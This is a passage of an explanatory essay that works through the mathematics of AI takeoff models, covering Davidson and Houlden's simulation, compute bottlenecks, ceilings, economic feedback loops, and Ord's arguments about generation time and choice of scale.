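The adjustments first almost triple the measured value and then cut it by more than a factor of three. A modest error in any of them could change whether software progress speeds up or slows down. Without the second adjustment, a factor of about 1.45, the final estimate would be 0.83 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down from the first doubling. Forethought's best guess for fixed hardware was 0.5 to 2, a factor of two either side of 1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by sampling *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2.

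The first adjustment requires converting capability into a number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden count software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. One reader doubted that this works for AI far above the human range, since perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could do in a month what a much more intelligent one could. Davidson replied that he starts from the effect of a small increase in capability, measured among humans, and assumes that each further increase helps as much. His inputs implied that ten times as much effective compute in training makes AI researchers about 4 times as productive, compared with 2.2 times in a survey of AI researchers he used as a check. He conceded that he may have given capability too much weight, although he thought the lower figure also had implausible implications.

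### The room for improvement

Software can't improve forever on the same chips, so Davidson and Houlden limit how far it can improve. They lower *r* by the same amount at each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. They acknowledge that this rule is very specific and could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

To estimate how far away the ceiling is, they start from human learning. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 30 years uses about 10^24 operations. They suppose that the company uses 10^28 operations to train its first fully automated researchers, which makes the training 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Because both figures are uncertain, they widen the estimate to between 100 and a million times.

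Davidson and Houlden then guess how much better than a human a learning system could be. The brain may get too little data for its size, and correcting that could give a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better data might give a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain, a factor of 3 to 100. Fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might give a factor of 3 to 30, and three other sources 3 to 10 each. Multiplied together, the low guesses give about four orders of magnitude and the high ones fourteen. They cut the fourteen to ten because it seemed extremely high and some gains might be counted twice.

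Adding the two parts gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. For comparison, Epoch found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose about 100-fold in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. The distance to the ceiling is the least certain input and rests mostly on judgement.

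### One run, doubling by doubling

The program is four lines long. At each step it doubles the level of software, adds the current doubling time to the clock, calculates the next doubling time from *λ* and *r*, and lowers *r*.

Davidson and Houlden set the first doubling time by assuming that software has recently doubled every three months. They start with Epoch's figure of eight or nine months for training efficiency to double, shorten it to six to include fine-tuning and similar techniques, and then to three because more efficient training also yields more capable AI. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes three-eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. If *r* is 1.2 and *λ* is 0.3, the next three take 11.0, 10.7 and 10.3 days.

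Meanwhile, *r* is falling. Software doubles four times in an ordinary year and accounts for half of AI progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight software doublings. The median ceiling is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings, and *r* falls by about 0.014 with each doubling. It drops below 1 after fifteen doublings. The sixteenth is the fastest, at 8.6 days, and each one after that takes longer than the last. The run completes three years of progress in a little over seven months and about 4.4 years of progress in the first year.

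Most of that progress comes from the jump at the start. If every doubling had taken 11.4 days, there would have been 32 doublings in the year, or four years of progress. In this run, the feedback loop adds less than half a year of progress.

The results vary widely with the inputs. With the other inputs at their medians, an initial speed-up of 2 gives about 1.1 years of progress in the first year, and a speed-up of 32 gives 6.7. Raising *r* to 3.6, with the speed-up back at 8, has a far larger effect. Software then completes 86 of the 88 doublings in about three months, and the fastest take about 20 minutes each.

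A company that has to train a new model for each improvement could hardly do so in 20 minutes. Davidson and Houlden therefore tested a variant in which, whenever the pace of progress doubles, the company uses one doubling of software to halve the length of its training runs instead of making its AI more capable. This changed the shares of simulation runs that met their thresholds for fast progress by at most two percentage points.

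### Many runs

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Davidson and Houlden run the model many times in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run randomly draws a speed-up, an *r*, a *λ* and a distance to the ceiling from their ranges. The first three are drawn log-uniformly, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The distance to the ceiling is equally likely to fall anywhere between 6 and 16 years.

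They report how many runs fit a given amount of AI progress into some period of one year or four months. The last column of the table adds a comparison they don't make, the share of runs that would do so if only the initial speed-up varied, the pace then stayed constant, and software had no ceiling.

| Progress at recent rates | Fitted into | Share of runs | Share with a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
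| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 percent. A simulation without a feedback loop would have given almost the same numbers. The loop makes more difference over four months, because runs with a high *r* make much of their progress in a short burst. Runs with a low *r* slow down, and over a full year the two effects roughly cancel.

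Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in recent years and might be more than 10 times as fast. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT's original model and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In the scenario, progress on that scale would begin with AI that can already do all the work of AI researchers.

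### What the percentages mean

The 57 percent is the share of simulated runs that crossed a threshold, given the ranges Davidson and Houlden chose. Running more simulations would make the figure more precise but no better supported. We can test a weather forecaster's percentages by checking whether it rains on about 60 of every 100 days given a 60 percent chance of rain. Nobody can test the 57 percent this way, because no takeoff has happened.

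Davidson and Houlden put the chance that software progress will accelerate after the initial jump at about 60 percent. This figure follows directly from the range they chose for *r*. Progress accelerates whenever *r* starts above 1, and 58 percent of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1 on the scale they use for sampling, so a reader can calculate the figure without running the simulation. If they had centred the range on 0.9 instead of 1.2, with the same width on that scale, the chance would have been 45 percent.

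They also conclude that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a major change in how AI works. No run could have contradicted this, because the ceiling allows at most 16 years of progress in any run. The conclusion is therefore supported only by their argument that a gain of 30 orders of magnitude would be extremely large.

The spread of results also doesn't reflect uncertainty about assumptions that stay the same in every run. For example, Davidson and Houlden always attribute half of recent progress to software. If the true share were a third, achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would take nine years' worth of software progress instead of six. They also assume smooth trends, so no run includes a radically new kind of AI or a sudden end to progress with current methods. They expect this to make very fast and very slow outcomes look too rare.

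The percentages can still help readers check whether their views are consistent. Anyone who accepts the equations and the ranges should accept roughly these percentages, so a reader who rejects them can look for the input they disagree with. Davidson and Houlden put the model online so that people can enter their own numbers.

### Is the paper too precise?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that it looks much more rigorous than its evidence justifies. The reader asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30, rather than 300 or 3 million, and found nothing in the paper that ruled out the larger numbers. Much of the estimate of the initial speed-up came from asking five people to guess. The reader worried that people who saw only the headline results would mistake the equations and Monte Carlo simulation for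 solid evidence, and that some might base important decisions on the results.

Davidson replied that the model is very simple and that the paper is long because he tried to estimate each input from several angles. He argued that without the simulation, the reasoning would be less transparent and other people couldn't test their own assumptions. He also pointed to the paper's warnings. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted". An earlier draft contained more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

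Davidson did concede that the range for fundamental improvements was especially poorly grounded, and that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the range in the simulation. He added qualifications to the paper and removed the word "exactly" from its opening description of what it forecasts. When another reader pointed out that much recent progress had come from training on the text of the internet, which AI researchers can't discover again, he called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

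The objection about the ceiling affects one headline result much more than the other. Davidson reran the simulation with room for up to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond human learning, instead of 10. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed, but the chance of fitting in ten years, originally about 15 to 20 percent, rose by about ten percentage points. Because a wider range for the ceiling makes the most dramatic outcomes more likely, doubts about the evidence for the ceiling are no reason to expect a slower takeoff. The three-year result depends mainly on the initial speed-up, and the evidence for that is mostly the opinions of a few researchers.

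## How do shortages and ceilings change the result?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that research labour accounts for half of software progress, however abundant it becomes. A different functional form would make extra labour almost useless once chips ran short. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power on experiments and 10 percent on the final training of models it released. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, most of the researchers might be unable to run experiments.

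### Computing power for experiments

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Researchers with little computing power can design their experiments more carefully and drop the unpromising ones, but at some point they have to try an idea out. Economists measure the ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), and usually build it into this formula:

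*F = [γ·K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))*

Here *F* is research output, *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *γ* (gamma) is the weight on computing power. If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use its limit, *F = K^γ·L^(1 − γ)*. Davidson and Houlden's fixed half is this case with *γ* = ½.

Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights. Labour then rises 1,000-fold while computing power stays fixed.

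| *σ* | Research output after the rise | Highest output that any amount of labour could give |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

With *σ* = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/*F* = ½·(1/*K*) + ½·(1/*L*). Adding labour shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first at ½, so *F* can never exceed 2. Davidson and Houlden calculated from their equation that 900 times as much labour would make progress 15 times as fast. With this elasticity and equal weights, the same increase would make progress less than twice as fast.

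Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the formula into a software feedback loop in which AI can fully replace human researchers. In effect, *F* takes the place of labour in Jones's equation, where *λ* stands for duplicated effort and *β* for how quickly ideas get harder to find. They derive a separate condition for an explosion in each of three cases. The last column below gives an example with *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.3 and equal weights.

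| *σ* | Condition for an explosion | Growth exponent in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | *λ* > *β* | 1.3 |
| exactly 1 | (1 − *γ*)·*λ* > *β* | 1 |
| below 1 | *β* < 0 | 0.7 |

With the same two drags, the model can therefore produce an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown, depending only on *σ*. All three cases start with an exponent of 1, because labour initially accounts for half of research output in each. The exponents diverge as AI labour becomes abundant. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires a negative *β*, meaning ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion without AI.

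The threshold at 1 is less sharp than the conditions suggest, because they describe what happens eventually. With *σ* = 0.9, research output could rise several hundredfold before a shortage of computing power made it level off.

The formula applies to other scarce inputs too. If AI could do every research task except choosing which questions to pursue, human judgement would be the fixed input, and *σ* would measure how well the other tasks could substitute for it.

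### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of AI companies. When computing power gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company minimising its research costs will use more computing power per employee. If the relative price of labour doubles, the formula implies that computing power per employee should rise by a factor of 2^*σ*. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

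In the first version of the estimate, the two inputs are labour and raw computing power. The elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, so if relative wages doubled, computing power per employee would rise about sixfold. On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. When those models become ten times as large, the same chips allow only a tenth as many full-size experiments. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the largest models equally. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model because it is negative, but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

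Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two descriptions. The first has somewhat better data behind it. But if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it fell from far above 1 to about zero.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that fraction to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be "badly wrong". The assumption also puts training computation on both sides of the equation, so the close fit to the data is weak evidence for the equation. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the first version's estimate fell to 0.89,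 which is on the other side of the threshold, though they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

Even a precise estimate of *σ* would describe companies with human researchers. The formula assumes that *σ* stays the same when labour becomes a thousand times as abundant, which no company has yet experienced.

The result also depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This fixed increase would delay the shortage, not remove it. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, the supply of useful experiments would keep growing.

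### Algorithms that need scale

Some of the most valuable improvements barely show up in small experiments. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by removing individual improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computation it then needed to perform as well. The improvements they tested had reduced the computation by a factor of less than 10 in total, and they estimated from other studies that the remaining ones contributed another factor of less than 10. At small scale, they could therefore account for a factor of less than 100.

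Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that are worth more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 11.7 doublings. The switch to an early form of the Transformer accounts for 8.5 of these, and a better way of dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data accounts for another 1.9. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

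A historical growth rate of algorithmic efficiency can therefore depend on growth in computing power. Suppose that nobody had improved the Transformer after 2017. The computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year, so the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM would still have risen. Researchers would have found steady algorithmic progress if they used the LSTM as the baseline, but none if they used the first Transformer. A modeller who takes the first figure and then holds computing power fixed is assuming that progress will continue without the growth in computing power that produced it. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this by lowering the returns to research in their model from 3 to 1.7.

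Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Modellers usually assume that capability is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training computation, *C = A·T*, so better algorithms can make up for any shortage of computation. They replace this with

*C = min(A, T)·T*,

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two numbers. Let *T* be fixed at 100. As *A* rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, just as before. After that it stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become, because they need larger training runs than the company can afford. The loop from better algorithms to more capable AI to still better algorithms is then broken. If *T* later doubles and a stock of unused algorithms is waiting, capability quadruples to 40,000.

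Cunningham and colleagues also caution against reading too much into this, because researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale as a result of expecting computing power to keep growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed budget, although academic laboratories do so to some extent. AI researchers confined to the same chips might look for such algorithms and find many. Gundlach and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because they describe what people discovered while training budgets were growing.

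### Acceleration that is narrow or brief

The models described so far represent capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues split it into the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms and the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow abilities are part of the feedback loop, so AI could get better quickly at AI research while its usefulness to hospitals or builders improved at an ordinary pace.

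For broad abilities to accelerate too, efficiency gains must keep improving them by enough. Suppose the growth exponent is 1.2, so each doubling of efficiency raises its own growth rate by about 15 percent. If each doubling also reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad abilities by 19 percent, the growth rate of those abilities falls by about 7 percent per doubling, even though efficiency goes to infinity.

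Cunningham and colleagues think such a split could arise because some tasks are easy to check. A program can quickly test whether new code runs faster or a mathematical proof is valid, so it is easier to train AI on these tasks. Other work may depend on scarce data. But they don't expect a clean division, because a system that excels only at optimizing algorithms might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost every kind of task.

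Acceleration in AI research could also be short-lived. Training a model involves several processes, and AI may be able to improve only some of them. If a training run divides its computation equally between two processes and AI cuts the computation needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand, the run still needs just over half the original computation. Efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on the improved process gains almost nothing. The arithmetic is the same as for labour and computing power with an elasticity of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It stalls unless AI begins to speed up work on the other process too.

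They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a new architecture was by far the largest source of past progress. The improvements easiest for AI to make may then be a poor guide to how much it can advance the whole field.

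Cunningham and colleagues point to one early sign that easy improvements run out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents' result is based on a single run, and later systems may keep finding improvements for longer.

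### Ceilings

Some processes can improve only up to a known limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code runs the chips at 50 percent efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows where their limits are.

A simple way to put a ceiling into the basic equation is to multiply the pace of progress by the fraction of the possible improvement that remains:

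*dA/dt = k·A^p·(1 − A/M)*

*M* is the highest possible efficiency. While *A* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. As *A* approaches *M*, the bracket falls to zero and progress stops. *A* follows an S-curve, which rises ever more steeply and then flattens out.

With a ceiling of 1,000, *A* in the explosive case from earlier (*p* = 1.3, *k* = 0.7 per year) reaches 26.6 after three years, compared with 27.5 without a ceiling. The growth rate rises until *A* reaches about 231, after 3.9 years, and then falls. *A* passes 900 after 4.7 years, at almost the same time as it would reach infinity without a ceiling. With a ceiling of 10,000, the growth rate peaks about five months later and is twice as high at its peak.

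A ceiling therefore removes the infinity but needn't prevent an explosion in practice, since efficiency in this example still rises 900-fold in under five years. People often object to takeoff models on the grounds that real exponential trends always turn into S-curves. That is a good reason to reject the infinity, but it is little help in predicting the next few years unless we also know where the ceiling is. Early measurements won't show where it is, since the two curves above differ by only about 3 percent after three years.

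Different processes can also reach their ceilings at different times. Overall progress would then look like a series of S-curves, and a slowdown might mean either that software was close to its limits or that researchers had exhausted one method and hadn't yet found the next.

### When AI pays for its own chips

All these constraints are tightest when computing power stays fixed, but in practice more capable AI brings in money that companies can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop already operates within individual companies, although laboratories still fund most of their spending with outside investment. The new chips can go to experiments, to running more AI researchers or to larger training runs. In the last case, the loop doesn't need better algorithms, because larger runs produce more capable AI, which brings in more revenue.

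The software loop in the earlier example was too weak to accelerate. The elasticities along the loop were 0.5 and 0.6, and the direct effect of efficiency on its own progress was 0.5. To combine this loop with the economic ones, Cunningham and colleagues first divide its strength by one minus the direct effect, which gives (0.5 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This division leaves the threshold at 1.

Suppose that one percent more capability raises revenue by 0.4 percent and that investment in chips rises in proportion to revenue. If one percent more training computation gives 0.5 percent more capability, the loop through larger training runs adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If one percent more computing power for research speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.6 percent, the loop through research adds (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.24. These bring the total to 1.04, so progress accelerates even though no single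 loop is strong enough to make it do so. These numbers are illustrative. Using rough real-world figures, Cunningham and colleagues found that the software loop alone was below the threshold but apparently getting stronger.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for any number of linked sectors. Suppose software and chip design each have a growth exponent of 0.8, so both would slow down in isolation, but a one percent improvement in either speeds up progress in the other by 0.3 percent. If both improve by one percent, the pace in each rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 percent. Both accelerate because the pace rises by a larger percentage than the technology. With a cross-effect of 0.1, the sum would be 0.9 and both would slow down. For sectors that differ, the modeller puts all the elasticities in a square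 table and calculates its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops. Growth is explosive if this eigenvalue exceeds 1.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, the model reached infinity within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI automates tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, because a task that only humans can do stops being a bottleneck once AI takes it over, but if the last few tasks take decades to automate, they can hold back everything else.

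Each added feedback loop makes acceleration more likely. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements, not model results. The loops with higher odds tend to be slower, since a company can install new software in a day but may need years to build a chip factory. The condition for an explosion doesn't account for these delays or for the minimum length of a research cycle.

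The economic loops can also run into shortages. Cunningham and colleagues mention shortages of electricity and capital, and the possibility that the economy won't grow fast enough to keep paying for larger investments. Politics can interrupt the loops too. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

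## Does the result survive a change in the mathematics?

Nearly all the models so far share two simplifications. They make the pace of progress proportional to a power of *A*, and they let *A* improve continuously, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. Ord drops both and finds that growth is usually still faster than exponential but usually no longer reaches infinity at a finite date.

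### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Suppose that *dA/dt = f(A)*, where *f* can be any rule that sets the pace of progress at each level of efficiency. As with the power law, we can find the date of infinity by adding up the time that each small gain takes, which is now *dA/f(A)*, from the starting value *A₀* upwards without end:

*t\* = ∫ dA/f(A)*, taken from *A₀* to ∞.

If the total is finite, *A* reaches infinity at that date. If the total is infinite, it never does. (The pace must also stay above zero all the way up, or growth would stop.)

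With a power law, the total time is finite whenever the exponent is above 1, so all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Other rules, such as *dA/dt = k·A·log A*, can produce faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. Here the percentage growth rate is *k·log A*, which rises without limit, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the total time is infinite, so *A* is still finite at every date. The logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, which makes *A* a double exponential. If *A* starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, *A* is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three, and a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros after ten.

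A small change to the rule can restore the date. The sum is finite with *A·(log A)²* but infinite again with *A·log A·log(log A)*.

Ord suggests that the *A·log A* rule could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log *A* because they learn a little from one another. The total pace is then proportional to *A·log A*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same rule because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers the range of such rules so narrow that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push a real process out of it. He thinks this intermediate kind of growth becomes likely only once a model includes the time each cycle of the loop takes.

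### Generation time

Ord calls the time between an AI system and the improved system it helps to build the generation time, by analogy with populations and nuclear chain reactions. Every feedback loop has one. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, and the howl gets louder in steps of that length. Listeners don't notice steps this short, so a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

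Consider the rule that progress is proportional to *A²*. In continuous time, with *A* starting at 1, the solution is *A = 1/(1 − t)*. It reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinity at time 1. Now suppose that the gains arrive only once per unit of time, so that each new value is the old one plus its square. The values are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

The number of digits roughly doubles with each step, which is again double-exponential growth. But each value is the sum of two finite numbers, so it can't be infinite. The stepwise version has reached 2 at time 1, when the continuous version has reached infinity.

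The same holds for any rule, however explosive, if the generation time is fixed or never falls below some minimum. It also holds for a continuous equation if the pace of improvement at each moment depends on how good the AI was one generation earlier.

Infinity therefore requires ever shorter generations, and Ord proves a theorem about how fast they must shrink. *A* reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

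- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains in *A* add up to an infinite total.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit. *A* then never reaches infinity, even if each generation multiplies it by 2^*A*. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01, the times add up to about 100.6. *A* reaches infinity at that time even if the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to it. The halving series from Solomonoff's argument meets both conditions, because faster computers shorten the time needed to design their successors.

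### Retraining and the shortest possible cycle

The most obvious source of delay in AI research is training. An AI system that discovers a better way to train models doesn't benefit from it until someone trains a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading system takes about three months and examines whether this delay would stop progress from accelerating.

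It concludes that the answer is no, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, as in the variant that Davidson and Houlden tested. On Forethought's central estimate, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To halve the training time as well, the company needs a sixth doubling. This lowers the growth exponent *p* from 1.2 to about 1.17. In an extreme scenario where one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, the company now needs two, and *p* falls from 2 to 1.5. The exponent stays above 1 in both cases.

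A simple spreadsheet model gives a longer delay. It starts with a system that took 100 days to train, and it devotes half of the computing power to continual retraining. With one set of inputs, software reaches infinity after 16 months instead of 5. If the first training run took only 30 days, it reaches infinity after 10 months. Forethought says the two methods differ because the calculation with six doublings assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs for years, while the spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives before they have done so. Both assume that a company can finish training faster by splitting it across enough chips, and both are only rough research notes.

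Both also let the training time shrink towards zero, but Ord expects it to reach a minimum that no further improvement can lower. Some other loops are much shorter. An AI system can redesign the software around it, such as its prompts and tools, in seconds, but Ord thinks the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. At the other extreme, replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades.

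Forethought's conclusion about acceleration can therefore be right for a while, even if the dates for reaching infinity are meaningless. Progress can still be fast with a minimum cycle time. Suppose the first five doublings in the halving series take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and no later doubling can take less than a month. Without the minimum, *A* would reach infinity after 48 months. With it, *A* grows 32-fold in the first 46.5 months, then doubles every month, growing another 4,096-fold in the following year.

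Ord considers roughly the following path plausible. Progress would first be exponential at a human pace, then accelerate as AI took over more of the research and generation times fell. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it approached some ceiling. An equation that reaches infinity in finite time might describe the accelerating stretch well but fail before and after it.

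### Step size in a simulation

A computer program that simulates growth over time usually moves forward in steps, even when the equation behind it is continuous. The modeller has to choose the length of the step, and near an infinity this choice has a large effect. Here is the *A²* rule again, starting from 1:

| Steps per unit of time | *A* at time 1 | First step at which *A* exceeds a million |
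|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | time 5 |
| 10 | 6.1 | time 1.6 |
| 100 | 30 | time 1.08 |
| continuous | infinite | just before time 1 |

Longer time steps delay the explosion because gains compound less often, just as yearly interest earns less than daily interest. The difference is modest for ordinary exponential growth. Under the *A²* rule, however, *A* reaches infinity in finite time if growth is continuous, but never does in a program with a fixed time step.

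If the modeller intends the process to be continuous, the delay from using discrete time steps is an error, which the modeller can fix by shortening the step until the results stop changing. But if a step represents a real training cycle, shortening it removes the generation time from the model. Two people could run the same rule and get different dates for an explosion only because they chose different step lengths.

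Davidson and Houlden's program avoids the error by moving from one doubling to the next and adding up the times, but this doesn't put a generation time into the model. When the stepwise sequence above goes from 42 to 1,806, it doubles more than five times in a single generation, so the average doubling takes less than a fifth of a generation. Doubling times can fall towards zero while the generation time stays fixed, so a very short doubling time in a simulation's output isn't necessarily absurd, but it doesn't prove that the process is heading for infinity.

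### The choice of scale

Models of intelligence or general capability, unlike models of efficiency, have the same problem with units as Bostrom's ratio. The choice of scale can determine whether growth is exponential or linear.

The improvement of chess programs can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Their strength has risen roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual measure. But an Elo rating is essentially a logarithm, with every 100 points multiplying a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. The same programs have therefore improved exponentially if we measure them by their odds of winning.

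If AI systems score 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 in four successive years, the score grows 8-fold, then 32-fold, then 128-fold, so its growth rate is rising. The base-2 logarithms of the same systems' scores are 1, 4, 9 and 16. These grow 4-fold, then 2.25-fold, then about 1.8-fold, so on this scale the growth rate is falling.

Ord points out that this choice has less effect on whether growth reaches infinity at a certain date. When a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so either both scales reach infinity at that date or neither does. But this doesn't hold for every pair of scales, because one measure of an ability can go to infinity while another only reaches 100 percent.

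The time horizon published by METR could grow to infinity within a few years even if the underlying error rate fell steadily, with no sudden jump. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. If a system starts with a 10 percent chance per hour of making a fatal mistake, and this rate falls by two percentage points a year, its time horizon is about 7 hours at the start, 35 hours after four years, 347 hours after 4.9 years and infinite after five.

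A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, however long the task. (METR couldn't measure this, because its longest tasks take about 16 hours.) Ord notes that such a system might still be unable to keep learning from experience, learn from few examples or be creative, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. He makes a similar point about effective compute. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, so even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that excels at tasks without such a check.

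An infinity in a takeoff model could come from the choice of scale rather than from the process being modelled. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, had an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates rather than from the black hole. In any case, Ord doubts that a time horizon could drive an explosion, because it measures how long a system can work without failing, and a system can improve at that without getting faster.

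### Why early data can't settle the matter

Measurements of past progress can't settle whether *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. That depends on whether the times *A* takes to pass through all its future values add up to a finite total. The values researchers have already observed took a finite time to pass through, whatever rule links *A* to the pace of progress, so whether the total is finite depends only on how the rule behaves beyond the data.

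To see what this means in practice, suppose a laboratory finds that efficiency is growing at a rate of 0.7 per year and that the elasticity of the pace with respect to *A* is 1.2. A power law with *p* = 1.2 fits both measurements. If *A* is currently about 148, so does the *A·log A* rule, whose elasticity is 1 + 1/log *A*. The two rules then give these results:

| Years after the measurement | Growth in *A*, power law | Growth in *A*, *A·log A* |
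|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13-fold | 2.12-fold |
| 2 | 5.2-fold | 5.0-fold |
| 7.14 | infinite | about 5,400-fold |

The elasticity stays at 1.2 under the power law, while under the other rule it slowly falls towards 1 without reaching it. Even a perfect measurement today couldn't distinguish the two, and after a year their predictions differ by less than half a percent. A modeller who reports a date for the infinity has assumed that the other rule is wrong.

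A rising growth rate is no better as a sign of hyperbolic growth. Suppose a capability measure grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and its growth rate went on rising by ten percentage points a month. The measure would grow roughly as *e^(0.05·t²)*, where *t* is in months, and would never reach infinity, though many people would conclude from the first three months that it was growing hyperbolically.

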